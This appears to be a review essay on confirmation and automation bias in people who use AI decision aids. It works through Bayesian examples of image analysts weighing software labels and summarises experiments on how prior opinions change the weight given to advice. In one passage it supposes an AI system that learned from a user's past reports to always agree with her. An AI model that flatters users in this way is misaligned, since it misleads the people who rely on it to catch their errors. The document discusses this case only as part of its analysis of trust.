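# Confirmation Bias in Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Pressure

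## Confirmation bias and advice from machines

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, favour or remember information that fits a belief one already holds, and to neglect what contradicts it. Most classic experiments on it involved people reasoning without machines. Today doctors, pilots and security analysts often work with decision support systems, software that recommends or ranks options but leaves the decision to a person. Part of that person's job is to catch the software's mistakes. They are less likely to catch them if they accept a recommendation because it matches a hunch, or adopt it and then look only for supporting evidence. A deadline also leaves them less time to look for evidence of any kind.

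### Searching, weighing, remembering

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), still the standard survey, distinguishes the bias from advocacy. A lawyer knows when she is building a one-sided case, whereas confirmation bias is mostly case-building that people do without noticing, even on questions where they have nothing at stake.

Confirmation bias affects how people search for evidence, weigh it and remember it. They look for the evidence they would expect to find if they were right. They also give supporting evidence more credit and try to explain the rest away. Nickerson describes an experiment in which two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking a school test. The group that believed the child came from a well-off home rated her performance above her grade level, and the group that believed the opposite rated it below. When the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked children and young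 adults to recall their theories and the evidence she had shown them, they tended to remember the evidence and theories as fitting together better than they had. Some misremembered the evidence and others their own theory.

Much of this stems from a mistake about what counts as support. An observation D supports a hypothesis H only to the extent that D is more likely when H is true than when H is false. The likelihood ratio, P(D | H) / P(D | not H), measures this. Suppose 80% of the missile launchers at a base are under camouflage nets, and so are 80% of the fuel trucks. The ratio is 1, so a net is no evidence that the vehicle under it is a launcher rather than a fuel truck. People often consider only the numerator, which would make the net look like good evidence of a launcher. Nickerson reports an argument by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth-Marom that neglect of the denominator accounts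 for much of what psychologists have labelled confirmation bias.

### The 2-4-6 task

The best-known demonstration of confirmation bias is a number puzzle from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that the triple followed a simple rule. To find the rule, they wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and learned after each one whether it fit. They could announce a rule once they felt highly confident of it.

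The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students thought of a narrower rule, such as "increasing by two", tried triples like 8, 10, 12, and were told each time that the triple fit the rule. Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule, while 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule. The six had tried an average of 8.0 triples before their first announcement, compared with 3.68 for the 22. The ratio of triples that conflicted with a student's stated reasons to triples that fitted them was 1.79 to 1 among the six and 0.24 to 1 among the 22.

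One 19-year-old tested 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, then said that each number was two more than the last. When told this was wrong, she proposed roughly the same idea, equal steps between the numbers, three times in different words. She then tried 1-4-9, whose steps are unequal, and found the answer 17 minutes after she began.

Wason's only time limit was to end sessions at 45 minutes, so people can make the error without being rushed. But he asked the students to use as few triples as they could, which may have encouraged some of them to stop early.

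### When looking for a yes is good practice

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that Wason's students had used a decent method on a puzzle where it fails. In this method, which they named the positive test strategy, people test a hypothesis by examining cases where they expect the property to appear. In the 2-4-6 task, every triple that fits the guess "increasing by two" also fits the true rule, so every positive test gets a yes. Only a triple the student expects to fail, such as 2-4-7, can expose the mistake. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the same guess would have been too broad. The positive test 1-3-5 would then have exposed the mistake, and no triple that broke the guess could have done so.

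Outside the laboratory, people seldom know which situation they are in, but they often know roughly how rare their target is. In a hypothetical archive of 1,000 photographed vehicles, 50 are launchers. An analyst's rule of thumb also picks out 50 vehicles, 40 of which are launchers. That leaves ten false alarms among the 50 she picked and ten missed launchers among the other 950. She therefore has a 20% chance of finding an error if she rechecks a vehicle she picked, compared with about 1% if she rechecks one she passed over. In general, when a hypothesis picks out about as many cases as there are targets, and targets make up a share p of all cases, the first chance is (1 − p)/p times the second, here 0.95/0.05, or 19.

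Klayman and Ha argued that most of what people form hypotheses about is rare in this sense, so checking cases where they expect a hit is often the best way to find out whether they are wrong. The exception is work in which a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. They give the example of a serious communicable disease, where re-examining people who tested negative is worthwhile.

An analyst who goes straight to the vehicle she suspects has therefore not yet shown any bias. Whether she is biased depends on whether the check could contradict her suspicion, and on what she does if it does. Klayman and Ha also noted that people tested more widely when they had enough tries and no pressure to decide quickly, and they proposed that people fall back on positive tests when conditions are less favorable. This is an early hint that deadlines may encourage positive testing, though the research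 did not involve machines.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking, regardless of what one believed before. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it.

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. She gave 80 students a simulated flying task in which they tracked a moving target, reported waypoints on a map and pressed a button when a gauge entered the red. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could err and that the other instruments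 were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the instruments. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

They underestimated the aid, putting the accuracy of its directives at about 82% when it was 94%. Over all 100 events, the students who used the aid responded correctly 88.67 times on average, compared with 83.68 for the others. The aid improved performance overall despite the bias, which is part of why the bias is hard to design away.

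In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator sees that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Both forms require that the evidence be available. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing in the cockpit contradicts it has made an error but has not shown automation bias. They also describe the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err keep discounting it even when it outperforms human judgement.

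The students in Skitka's experiment did not need an opinion of their own to make mistakes, which distinguishes automation bias from confirmation bias. For example, software might label a long vehicle in a satellite photograph "missile launcher", and an image analyst might accept the label. This is confirmation bias if she already suspected a launcher after reading about a convoy that morning, and automation bias if she had no view and took the label instead of zooming in. Her written report would read the same in both cases, but changing the label to "crane truck" would show which bias was at work. An analyst who suspected a launcher would probably doubt the software and keep looking, while one with no suspicion would write "crane truck". A general warning not to trust the software might help the analyst with no prior view and do little for the one who trusts her own hunch.

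### Two routes into AI-assisted decisions

Confirmation bias can affect work with AI in two ways. In the first, a person has already formed an opinion, the prior judgement, and assesses the AI's advice in light of it. They readily accept congruent advice, which agrees with the prior judgement, but closely scrutinise or quickly dismiss incongruent advice, which departs from it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinise its reasoning less. The worst outcome is false confirmation, in which the AI makes the same error as the person and so reinforces their wrong prior judgement. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for this among pathologists in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*.

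In the second route, a person with no view, or a faint one, adopts the AI's answer and then interprets later evidence to fit it. Suppose the analyst who accepted "missile launcher" without an opinion now opens last week's photographs of the same shed. She thinks a tarpaulin looks like camouflage and some tyre tracks look about the right width. Unlike someone who simply follows the machine, she is attempting verification, that is, checking an AI output against evidence that does not come from that output. But she reads whatever she finds as support. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) saw a pattern of this kind when they let people research an AI's answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. This means that time spent checking does not guarantee a real check, though it does not prove one-sided reading, since people can also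 find honest-looking support for a wrong answer on the web.

### Judge, see the advice, judge again

Researchers who study how a prior judgement filters advice have to record that judgement before the advice can influence it. Psychologists call the usual design the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and gave their own prediction and confidence rating again. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses the same order in a game where players act as city managers and forecast numbers, with advice labelled as coming from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert.

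When the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight on advice, the share of the distance towards the advice that the person covers:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an analyst counts 40 vehicles at a depot, the software counts 60, and she settles on 45. She has moved 5 of a possible 20, so her weight of advice is 0.25, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the software) to 1 (adopting its figure). *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. It found that people moved on average 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% when the descriptions were neutral, and 48% when they suggested high quality. So people usually give their own estimate more weight than the advice, but they still move towards an adviser they have reason to think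 poor.

For answers that are not numbers, researchers count how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's, a measure that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction. Neither measure shows whether people were right to change their answers, which depends on whether the advice was correct. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong.

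Both measures also fail when the software's answer matches the analyst's, which is when confirmation bias is most likely. If the software's count is also 40, the formula divides by zero, and if its label matches hers, she has nothing to switch to. If its count is 41, a shift of a single vehicle gives a weight of 1. The effect of agreement on the analyst shows up better in the two confidence ratings, or in whether she goes on to check.

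Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for observing whether they follow its advice. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials.

### Time pressure at work and in the laboratory

Time pressure means a deadline short enough to change how a person gathers or weighs evidence. In operations it often comes from a queue. If two hundred images are waiting, each minute spent on one leaves less time for the others, even when no single image has a time limit. Sometimes the pressure comes from an event, such as a vehicle driving off or a satellite passing out of range, after which a correct answer is useless. Tempo, the pace at which colleagues and opponents make decisions, can also put pressure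 on an analyst for a whole shift without any single deadline.

A laboratory countdown is simpler than a queue. The experimenter gives everyone the same number of seconds, and usually nothing else is waiting. Rosbach and colleagues used a timer of this sort. It shows fairly clearly what happens when people have less time for a case, but it doesn't let them choose where to save time, as a queue does. An analyst with two hundred images can skip the check on some of them, and the ones where the software agrees with her are an obvious choice.

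A countdown on a single task also leaves out competition for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed human factors research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that operators grow complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and that simple practice does not eliminate this complacency. Skitka's simulation was closer to real operations in this respect. The student participants had several things to watch at once, and a gauge in the red returned to normal after ten seconds, so a slow response counted as a miss.

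Jovchevski and colleagues hold that errors made under an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias, even when contrary evidence was available. For example, if an analyst has eight seconds for each image but needs a minute to check it, whoever set the pace is at fault for the errors.

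## When it is reasonable to discount advice that disagrees

An analyst who keeps her answer after an AI contradicts it may be showing confirmation bias, or she may have good reason to think the AI is wrong. To tell which, we need to know how much the advice should have changed her confidence. By Bayes' rule, her odds that her answer is right should equal her odds before the advice multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the advice.

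### Two opinions with independent errors

Suppose the analyst has to say whether a vehicle in a photograph is a missile launcher, and that half the vehicles she sees are launchers. She is right 70% of the time and the software 80%, on launchers and other vehicles alike. Their errors are independent, so knowing that one of them is wrong about a photograph says nothing about the other. There are four possible outcomes:

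- Both are right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
- Only the software is right: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- Only the analyst is right: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- Both are wrong: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

They agree on 62% of photographs (0.56 + 0.06), and when they do, their shared answer is right 0.56/0.62 = 90% of the time. They disagree on the other 38%, where the software is right 0.24/0.38 = 63% of the time.

Odds give the same result more quickly. The analyst starts with odds of 7 to 3 in favour of her own answer. The software is four times as likely to agree with her when she is right as when she is wrong (0.8 against 0.2), so agreement multiplies her odds by 4 and disagreement divides them by 4. After a disagreement, her odds are 7 to 12, a probability of 37%.

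On average, then, she should side with the software when they disagree. But her 70% is an average over sharp and blurred photographs. On a sharp one she may be 95% sure, and if she is right in 95% of such cases, the software's disagreement lowers the probability that she is right only to 83%. She should then be less confident but keep her answer. If her errors and the software's are independent, she should keep her answer whenever her justified confidence in a case is higher than the software's accuracy.

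Agreement would have raised the same analyst's confidence from 95% to only 99%. A confident person who hardly reacts to advice that agrees and reacts more to advice that disagrees may therefore be following Bayes' rule.

### When both make the same mistakes

An analyst's errors and the software's are often not independent. A tarpaulin that hides a vehicle from the analyst may hide it from the software too. When both tend to make errors on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

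If the analyst is still right on 70% of photographs and the software on 80%, but both are wrong on 15% instead of 6%, then the software alone is right on 15%, which is the analyst's 30% error rate minus the 15% that both get wrong. The analyst alone is right on 20% − 15% = 5%, and both are right on the remaining 65%.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 65% |
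| Only the software right | 24% | 15% |
| Only the analyst right | 14% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 15% |
| Shared answer right when they agree | 90% | 81% |
| Software right when they disagree | 63% | 75% |

When the analyst and the software agree, they are now right 0.65/0.80 = 81% of the time, hardly better than the 80% the software achieves alone. When they disagree, the software is right 0.15/0.20 = 75% of the time. Agreement multiplies the odds that the analyst is right by a little under 2, while disagreement divides them by 7. She should therefore take less comfort from agreement and pay more attention to disagreement than if the errors were independent, but confirmation bias would push her to do the opposite.

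The 75% figure applies to whichever of the two is more accurate. If the analyst were right 80% of the time and the software 70%, and both were still wrong in 15% of cases, she would be right in 75% of their disagreements and could reasonably overrule the software.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures the overlap as the covariance of the two sets of errors. For yes-or-no answers, this is the share of cases that both get wrong minus the share expected if the errors were independent, here 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09. A positive covariance means the errors overlap more than they would by chance.

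People who ignore the overlap treat agreement as independent corroboration when both opinions rest partly on the same evidence, an error economists call correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give a medical example of how much independence can matter in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm on 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if half of the doctor's false alarms are also the AI's, the chance after two flags is only about 9%.

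Correlation neglect can make even an informative AI harmful. In Amin and colleagues' model, the person and the AI each average a number of equally reliable clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Suppose an analyst has ten clues and the AI has five, four of which are also hers. If she weights the two estimates ten to five, she counts the four shared clues twice. With the error variance of a single clue set to 1, her combined estimate has a variance of 23/225, or 0.102. Ignoring the AI would have given a slightly lower variance of 0.100, and counting each clue once would have lowered it to 0.091.

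Data on real questions show this kind of overlap in errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared lay people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 952 test questions that ranged from graduate-level science to detecting deception. The model got 68.9% right, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. If their errors had been independent, the people would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5% of questions, but this happened on 8.9%. Both were wrong on about 22%, compared with 16% under independence, although their wrong answers could differ because many questions had more than two possible answers.

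Part of this overlap comes from pooling easy and hard material. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the people scored 12.5% and the model 19.3%. The errors overlapped less on two of the deception tasks. In one, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. An organisation therefore has to measure the overlap on its own task to know how much weight to give agreement.

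### When the AI's quality is unknown

The analyst may also not know how accurate the software is. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be a good system, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right 50% of the time. She is still right 70% of the time, her errors are independent of the software's, and nobody ever tells her the true answer.

A good system agrees with her when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A poor system agrees with her half the time. After one agreement, her belief that the system is good should rise from 50% to 0.66/(0.66 + 0.50) = 57%. After one disagreement, it should fall to 0.34/(0.34 + 0.50) = 40%. Ten agreements in a row would raise it from 50% to 94%.

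It can therefore be rational for the user to trust a system because it agrees with her. Her own answers are right more often than not, so they give her a rough check on the system. If she were only guessing, she would learn nothing about the system from its agreement. The surer she is of her answer, the more a disagreement should lower her belief that the system is good. If she had been 95% sure, that belief should have fallen to 22%.

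Becoming more confident in an answer after the system agrees is not in itself a bias either. Averaged over the two possibilities, the system is right 70% of the time, so one agreement should raise her confidence in her answer from 70% to 84%. A disagreement should lower it from 70% to 50% and also lower her opinion of the system. If she lowers her opinion of the system but stays 70% confident in her answer, she has made only one of the two adjustments.

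Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) built a theory of the news business on this reasoning in *Media Bias and Reputation*. A Bayesian reader who is unsure of a newspaper's quality will think better of it when its reports match her expectations. Newspapers in the model therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs to gain a reputation for quality, even though this can leave everyone worse off. The slant is weaker when readers get independent evidence of what happened.

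Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, a plain-language account of the theory, gives the example of a newspaper report that Elvis has been seen in Central Park. Readers would reasonably conclude that the newspaper had poor information. A surprising report that proves true raises their trust instead. Similarly, if the analyst learns that the system was right when it contradicted her, her belief that it is good should rise to 64%, whereas the disagreement alone would have lowered it to 40%. If she never learns which of them was right, she loses trust in a good system because of the cases in which it could have corrected her.

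How much she should trust a system for agreeing with her also depends on which kinds of system she considers possible. Suppose the alternative to the good system is one that has learned from her past reports to give the answer she would give, so it always agrees with her. One agreement should then lower her belief that she has the good system from 50% to 40%.

A person's own reasoning may also be biased. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models people who judge sources against their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume is unbiased, and who never learn the truth. Small biases can then lead to large differences in whom they trust and make them overconfident in their own judgement.

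The effect is greatest when a person's own reasoning is weak. Suppose her conclusions correlate with the truth at only 0.2. A perfect source would correlate with her conclusions at 0.2, and a mediocre one, whose correlation with the truth is 0.5, at 0.1. If she and the mediocre source share a slant that adds 0.1 to the correlation between them, she cannot tell that source from a perfect one by agreement alone. Her inference follows the rules of probability but starts from a false assumption.

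Uncertainty about quality can also justify making little use of an AI. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a forecaster who will use an AI's forecast only if doing so can never leave her worse off on average, whichever of the quality levels she considers possible is the true one. If the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to offset each other, she can always gain by giving the forecast a little weight, provided that it has at least some minimum relation to the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, she has such a guarantee only when

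γ < δ × (share of the variance in her own forecasts that is noise)

where γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that she considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. An expert whose forecasts contain little noise can seldom meet this condition, so ignoring the AI may be her only safe policy.

Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The ForecastBench correlation is probably high partly because an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts miss in the same direction. Combining the forecasts cautiously, so as never to lose accuracy, gave no improvement on ForecastBench and reduced the squared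 error by about 3% on the experiments. A forecaster who would accept a likely gain instead of this strict standard could use the AI more freely.

All these percentages depend on what a person assumes about the system. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) measured experimentally how people update on AI advice. They point out that no unique Bayesian answer exists when people do not know how a system arrives at its recommendations. Before researchers call someone biased, they need to know what that person believed about the system.

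### Misreading the evidence

The people in these models recognise which hypothesis the evidence supports, even when they misjudge how strong it is. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models someone who sometimes misreads which hypothesis the evidence supports. She starts with even odds between two hypotheses and receives a series of signals, each of which points to the true one with probability θ. Once she leans towards one hypothesis, she misreads each contrary signal as a supporting one with a fixed probability q. She reads supporting signals correctly, does not know that she misreads any signals, and otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

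Suppose she leans towards the false hypothesis. A signal supports it with probability 1 − θ, and she misreads a contrary signal as support with probability q, so she sees support with probability (1 − θ) + qθ. If this is more than one half, which happens when q > 1 − 1/(2θ), further evidence tends to strengthen her mistaken belief. For signals that are right 75% of the time, the threshold is q = 1/3.

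At q = 1/2, the same signals seem to her to support her false belief 62.5% of the time. Starting with no opinion, she has about a 13% chance of becoming permanently certain of the wrong hypothesis. If the signals are right only 60% of the time, the chance is 34%. Without the bias, she would eventually reach the truth in both cases.

In the model, an observer who knows about her bias would sometimes bet against her opinion, even after seeing only how many signals she counted on each side and not the signals themselves. With θ = 0.6 and q = 0.5, there is a 27% chance that the observer would do so after 50 signals. On average, she still favours the right hypothesis but is too confident in it. If she has only recently changed her mind, she is likely to be underconfident, because she had been misreading evidence that supported her new view.

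Rabin and Schrag distinguish confirmation bias from no longer paying attention. They cite an experiment in which about 90 people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who began with very blurred pictures eventually identified them, compared with more than half of those who began with slightly blurred ones. Early guesses interfered with recognition, but people who stop processing all new information once they feel sure may just be saving effort. Overlooking only contrary evidence is different, and in their model it would have much the same effect as misreading it.

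The more ambiguous a signal is, the easier it is to misread. An analyst who wants to keep her view can misread a blurred photograph or a long AI-written explanation much more easily than the label "not a launcher", which is so clear that she has to reject it openly.

Rabin and Schrag also describe how a sensible judgement can lead to a mistake. A teacher may reasonably interpret an unclear exam answer in light of what she knows about the student, but she should not then treat the resulting grade as fresh evidence of the student's ability. Similarly, an analyst may reasonably doubt software that contradicts a well-founded view, but she should not then cite the software's supposed mistake as further support for that view.

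### Telling bias from distrust

People can appear to favour their own opinions even when nobody misreads anything. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, simulated four decision makers who wander among 1,000 people, like officers on patrol, and decide whom to detain. Each officer starts with a belief z, between 0 and 1, that a person is guilty, and then receives advice:

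updated belief = z^β + ε

The officer detains the person if the result is at least 0.5. β is the slant of the advice, where 1 is neutral, lower values favour detention and higher values favour release. ε is random noise, which is zero for an algorithm and can reach 0.25 or 0.5 in either direction for a human adviser. For example, advice with β = 2 lowers an officer's 0.6 to 0.36, so he lets the person go, but noise from a human adviser may raise the result above 0.5 again.

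When the advice was slanted, noise moved the number of detentions back towards its level under neutral advice, as if the officers had returned to their prior beliefs. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied suggest that this could be mistaken for confirmation bias, although they had programmed none into the model. The resemblance holds only for the totals, since the noise was as likely to raise a belief as to lower it. The assumption that algorithms give noiseless advice also fits chatbots poorly, because their answers can vary between runs. Still, the simulation shows why researchers cannot infer biased reading from group totals alone.

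They need case-by-case records from the judge-advisor design and the correct answer for each case, so that they can work out how far the errors overlap. They can also split people's accuracy by whether the AI was right, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* does. Xu and colleagues did this for the questions on which their model was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests overreliance but does not show whether people accepted the suggestions because they matched a hunch.

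Researchers should also ask people beforehand how accurate they think the system is, then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much its advice should change their confidence. Someone who thinks it is right 55% of the time has good reason to change very little. But general doubt about a system weakens advice that agrees and advice that disagrees equally. If the analyst expects the system to be right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent of hers, its first piece of advice should multiply the odds on her answer by 7/3 if it agrees and divide them by 7/3 if it disagrees. General doubt therefore can't explain a larger response to agreement. If the system tends to make the same errors she does, she should respond more to disagreement.

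Dismissing a system's advice more often when it disagrees can be reasonable, because its alerts and all-clears may not be equally reliable. To check this, researchers need to know how accurate the system is on each kind of case and how common each kind is. If only 5% of vehicles are launchers and the software correctly classifies 80% of launchers and 80% of other vehicles, only about 17% of its launcher alerts are correct. An analyst who dismisses most alerts and accepts most all-clears is therefore probably right, though she may look stubborn.

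Experiments can go further by assigning the advice at random, so that some people see congruent and others incongruent advice on the same photograph. Assigning the prior belief at random also helps because, as Rabin and Schrag note, people who already disagree may read evidence differently, whatever they currently believe.

The next case also helps show whether a disagreement has really lowered the analyst's opinion of the system. If it has, she should give less weight to the system's next agreement as well. In the example with even odds on a good or a poor system, that agreement should now raise her confidence from 70% to 82%, rather than to 84% as it would have before the disagreement. A two-point difference is too small to detect in one person on one photograph, so this test would need many cases from each analyst.

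## How a prior opinion changes the weight given to AI advice

People accept AI advice more readily when it agrees with what they already think. Careful people do this too, because someone who believes a vehicle is a launcher has no reason to reject software that labels it a launcher. A person shows confirmation bias by gaining too much confidence when the advice agrees or losing too little when it disagrees. Most of the experiments below recorded participants' judgements before showing them the advice, which makes it possible to check for this bias. None of them varied a deadline, so they do not provide evidence about the effect of time pressure.

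### Professionals and their first diagnosis

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) studied mental health professionals and psychology students who knew how to assess and triage patients. Participants read a patient description, made a preliminary diagnosis, and then saw a mock AI system's assessment and triage advice. They trusted the advice more, and were more inclined to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis.

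Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, but unbiased Bayesian reasoners could behave similarly. The result would show bias only if agreement raised participants' trust in the AI by more than their confidence in their own diagnosis justified, which cannot be determined by comparing acceptance rates.

*'Just like I thought'* (2023) compared automation bias and confirmation bias as explanations of how street-level bureaucrats, who deal with the public directly, respond to AI recommendations. The bureaucrats trusted the recommendations if these confirmed their professional judgement. Scholars of public administration use the term "selective adherence" for following advice only when it fits one's existing beliefs, including stereotypes. For example, a benefits officer who suspects applicants from one district of fraud might act on the software's alerts about them but dismiss identical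 alerts about everyone else. If the software learned from past decisions by officers with the same suspicion, its alerts are poor evidence that the suspicion is right.

### When a symptom checker agrees

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, measured confidence as well as choices. Their 81 participants, most of them under 35, each read eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each, they picked one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and listened to a recommendation with two or three sentences of reasons. Then they chose and rated again. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that the "AI" agreed with each person on four randomly chosen cases and contradicted them on the other four.

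Participants changed their diagnosis in 148 of 324 cases (45.7%) when the AI contradicted it and in 4 of 324 (1.2%) when the AI agreed. Their average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42 when the AI agreed but fell only from 4.42 to 4.34 when it disagreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this difference in confidence as a sign of confirmation bias, because someone equally sensitive to both kinds of advice would lose about as much confidence from disagreement as they gain from agreement.

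The averages do not support that reading, because after a contradiction nearly half the ratings referred to the AI's diagnosis instead of the original one. The analyst in the earlier example started 70% sure of her answer. Agreement from the software justified raising that to 90%, while disagreement justified switching to the software's answer with 63% confidence. Even without any bias, her stated confidence would therefore rise by 20 points after agreement and fall by 7 after disagreement.

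Stronger evidence comes from the people who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it. Their confidence fell by only 0.36 points, although people sure enough to keep their diagnosis should usually react more to disagreement than to agreement. However, they may have kept it only when they found the AI's reasons weak, whereas the average gain after agreement includes everyone, convinced or not. This part of the result therefore suggests confirmation bias but does not prove it.

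Participants also took an average of 6.0 seconds to give their final diagnosis after the AI contradicted them, compared with 2.7 seconds after it agreed. It makes sense to think longer about a disagreement, but this means people give less thought to a mistake when the AI makes the same one. How often that happened is unknown, because the researchers did not score any diagnosis as right or wrong.

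### Sixty thousand revised estimates

Kovach and colleagues could score estimates against correct answers, and they had far more data. They showed each of 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21. An AI then said either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. Accurate estimates improved their chance of a bonus. Everyone had the same 60-second limit per round, and participants finished over 98% of rounds in time.

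The AI correctly classified 82.5% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. If its errors were independent of the participants' errors, an answer of "over 21" should have multiplied the odds that the person was over 21 by 0.825/0.30 = 2.75, and an answer of "under 21" should have divided them by 0.70/0.175 = 4. The table compares estimates calculated from these ratios with the participants' average estimates.

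| First estimate that the person is over 21 | AI's advice | Estimate by Bayes' rule | Average revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 7% | 32% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | 69% | About 53% |
| About 70% | Over 21 | 87% | About 70% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | 23% | About 47% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 91% | 78% |

The results were nearly the opposite of what confirmation bias predicts. People who were almost certain changed their estimates much more than they should have when the AI contradicted them, while people in the middle, who had no strong opinion to defend, changed theirs too little. Agreement had almost no effect. Among people who already thought it at least 62% likely that the person was over 21, the average estimate stayed the same when the AI agreed.

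People were wrong to disregard the AI's agreement, even though their errors overlapped with the AI's. The accuracy and agreement rates that Kovach and colleagues report imply that the person and the AI were both wrong on about 12% of faces, compared with 9% if their errors had been independent. Agreement should still have multiplied the odds that a person's answer was correct by about 2.5.

Kovach and colleagues found that a very simple rule describes the averages well. Under this rule, people treat the advice as a statement that their estimate has to be compatible with. If they already think the person is probably over 21, "more likely over 21" gives them nothing to do. If they think otherwise, they move part of the way to 50%:

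new estimate = 0.44 × old estimate + 0.56 × 50%

For a first estimate of 2.5%, the rule gives 29%, close to the 32% observed. With one adjustable number, it captured 91% of the variation that any rule could have predicted, while a flexible version of Bayes' rule with three adjustable numbers captured 42%. The Bayesian version still fitted worse when Kovach and colleagues treated reports of 0 or 100 as less extreme beliefs. They tested this because people who put the slider at 0 or 100 may not feel certain, which would make their large moves more sensible.

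A person who follows this rule gains no confidence when a wrong AI agrees with her, but nothing prompts her to notice her mistake either. The pattern was the same in the 14,306 rounds where the AI was wrong as in the other rounds.

Several differences between the experiments may explain why agreement raised confidence in the symptom experiment but not in this one. The symptom checker gave reasons, which participants could take as new support for their diagnosis, whereas the face-reading AI gave only a label. Kovach and colleagues also paid for accuracy and reminded participants that they did not have to change their estimate, and in 78.6% of rounds participants left it unchanged. Some may not have wanted to move the slider yet again, after many rounds, when nothing had challenged their estimate. It is unsafe to assume that agreement always inflates confidence until someone varies both the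 reasons and the incentives within one experiment.

### Radiologists and overlapping information

Kovach and colleagues also summarise and partly reanalyse an experiment with radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised in November 2025). The radiologists judged how likely it was that an X-ray showed a given condition, such as pneumonia, and the AI supplied its own probability. The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, although the AI was often more accurate than they were.

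Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. A generalised form of Bayes' rule can express the first error:

new odds = (likelihood ratio of the advice)^a × (old odds)^b

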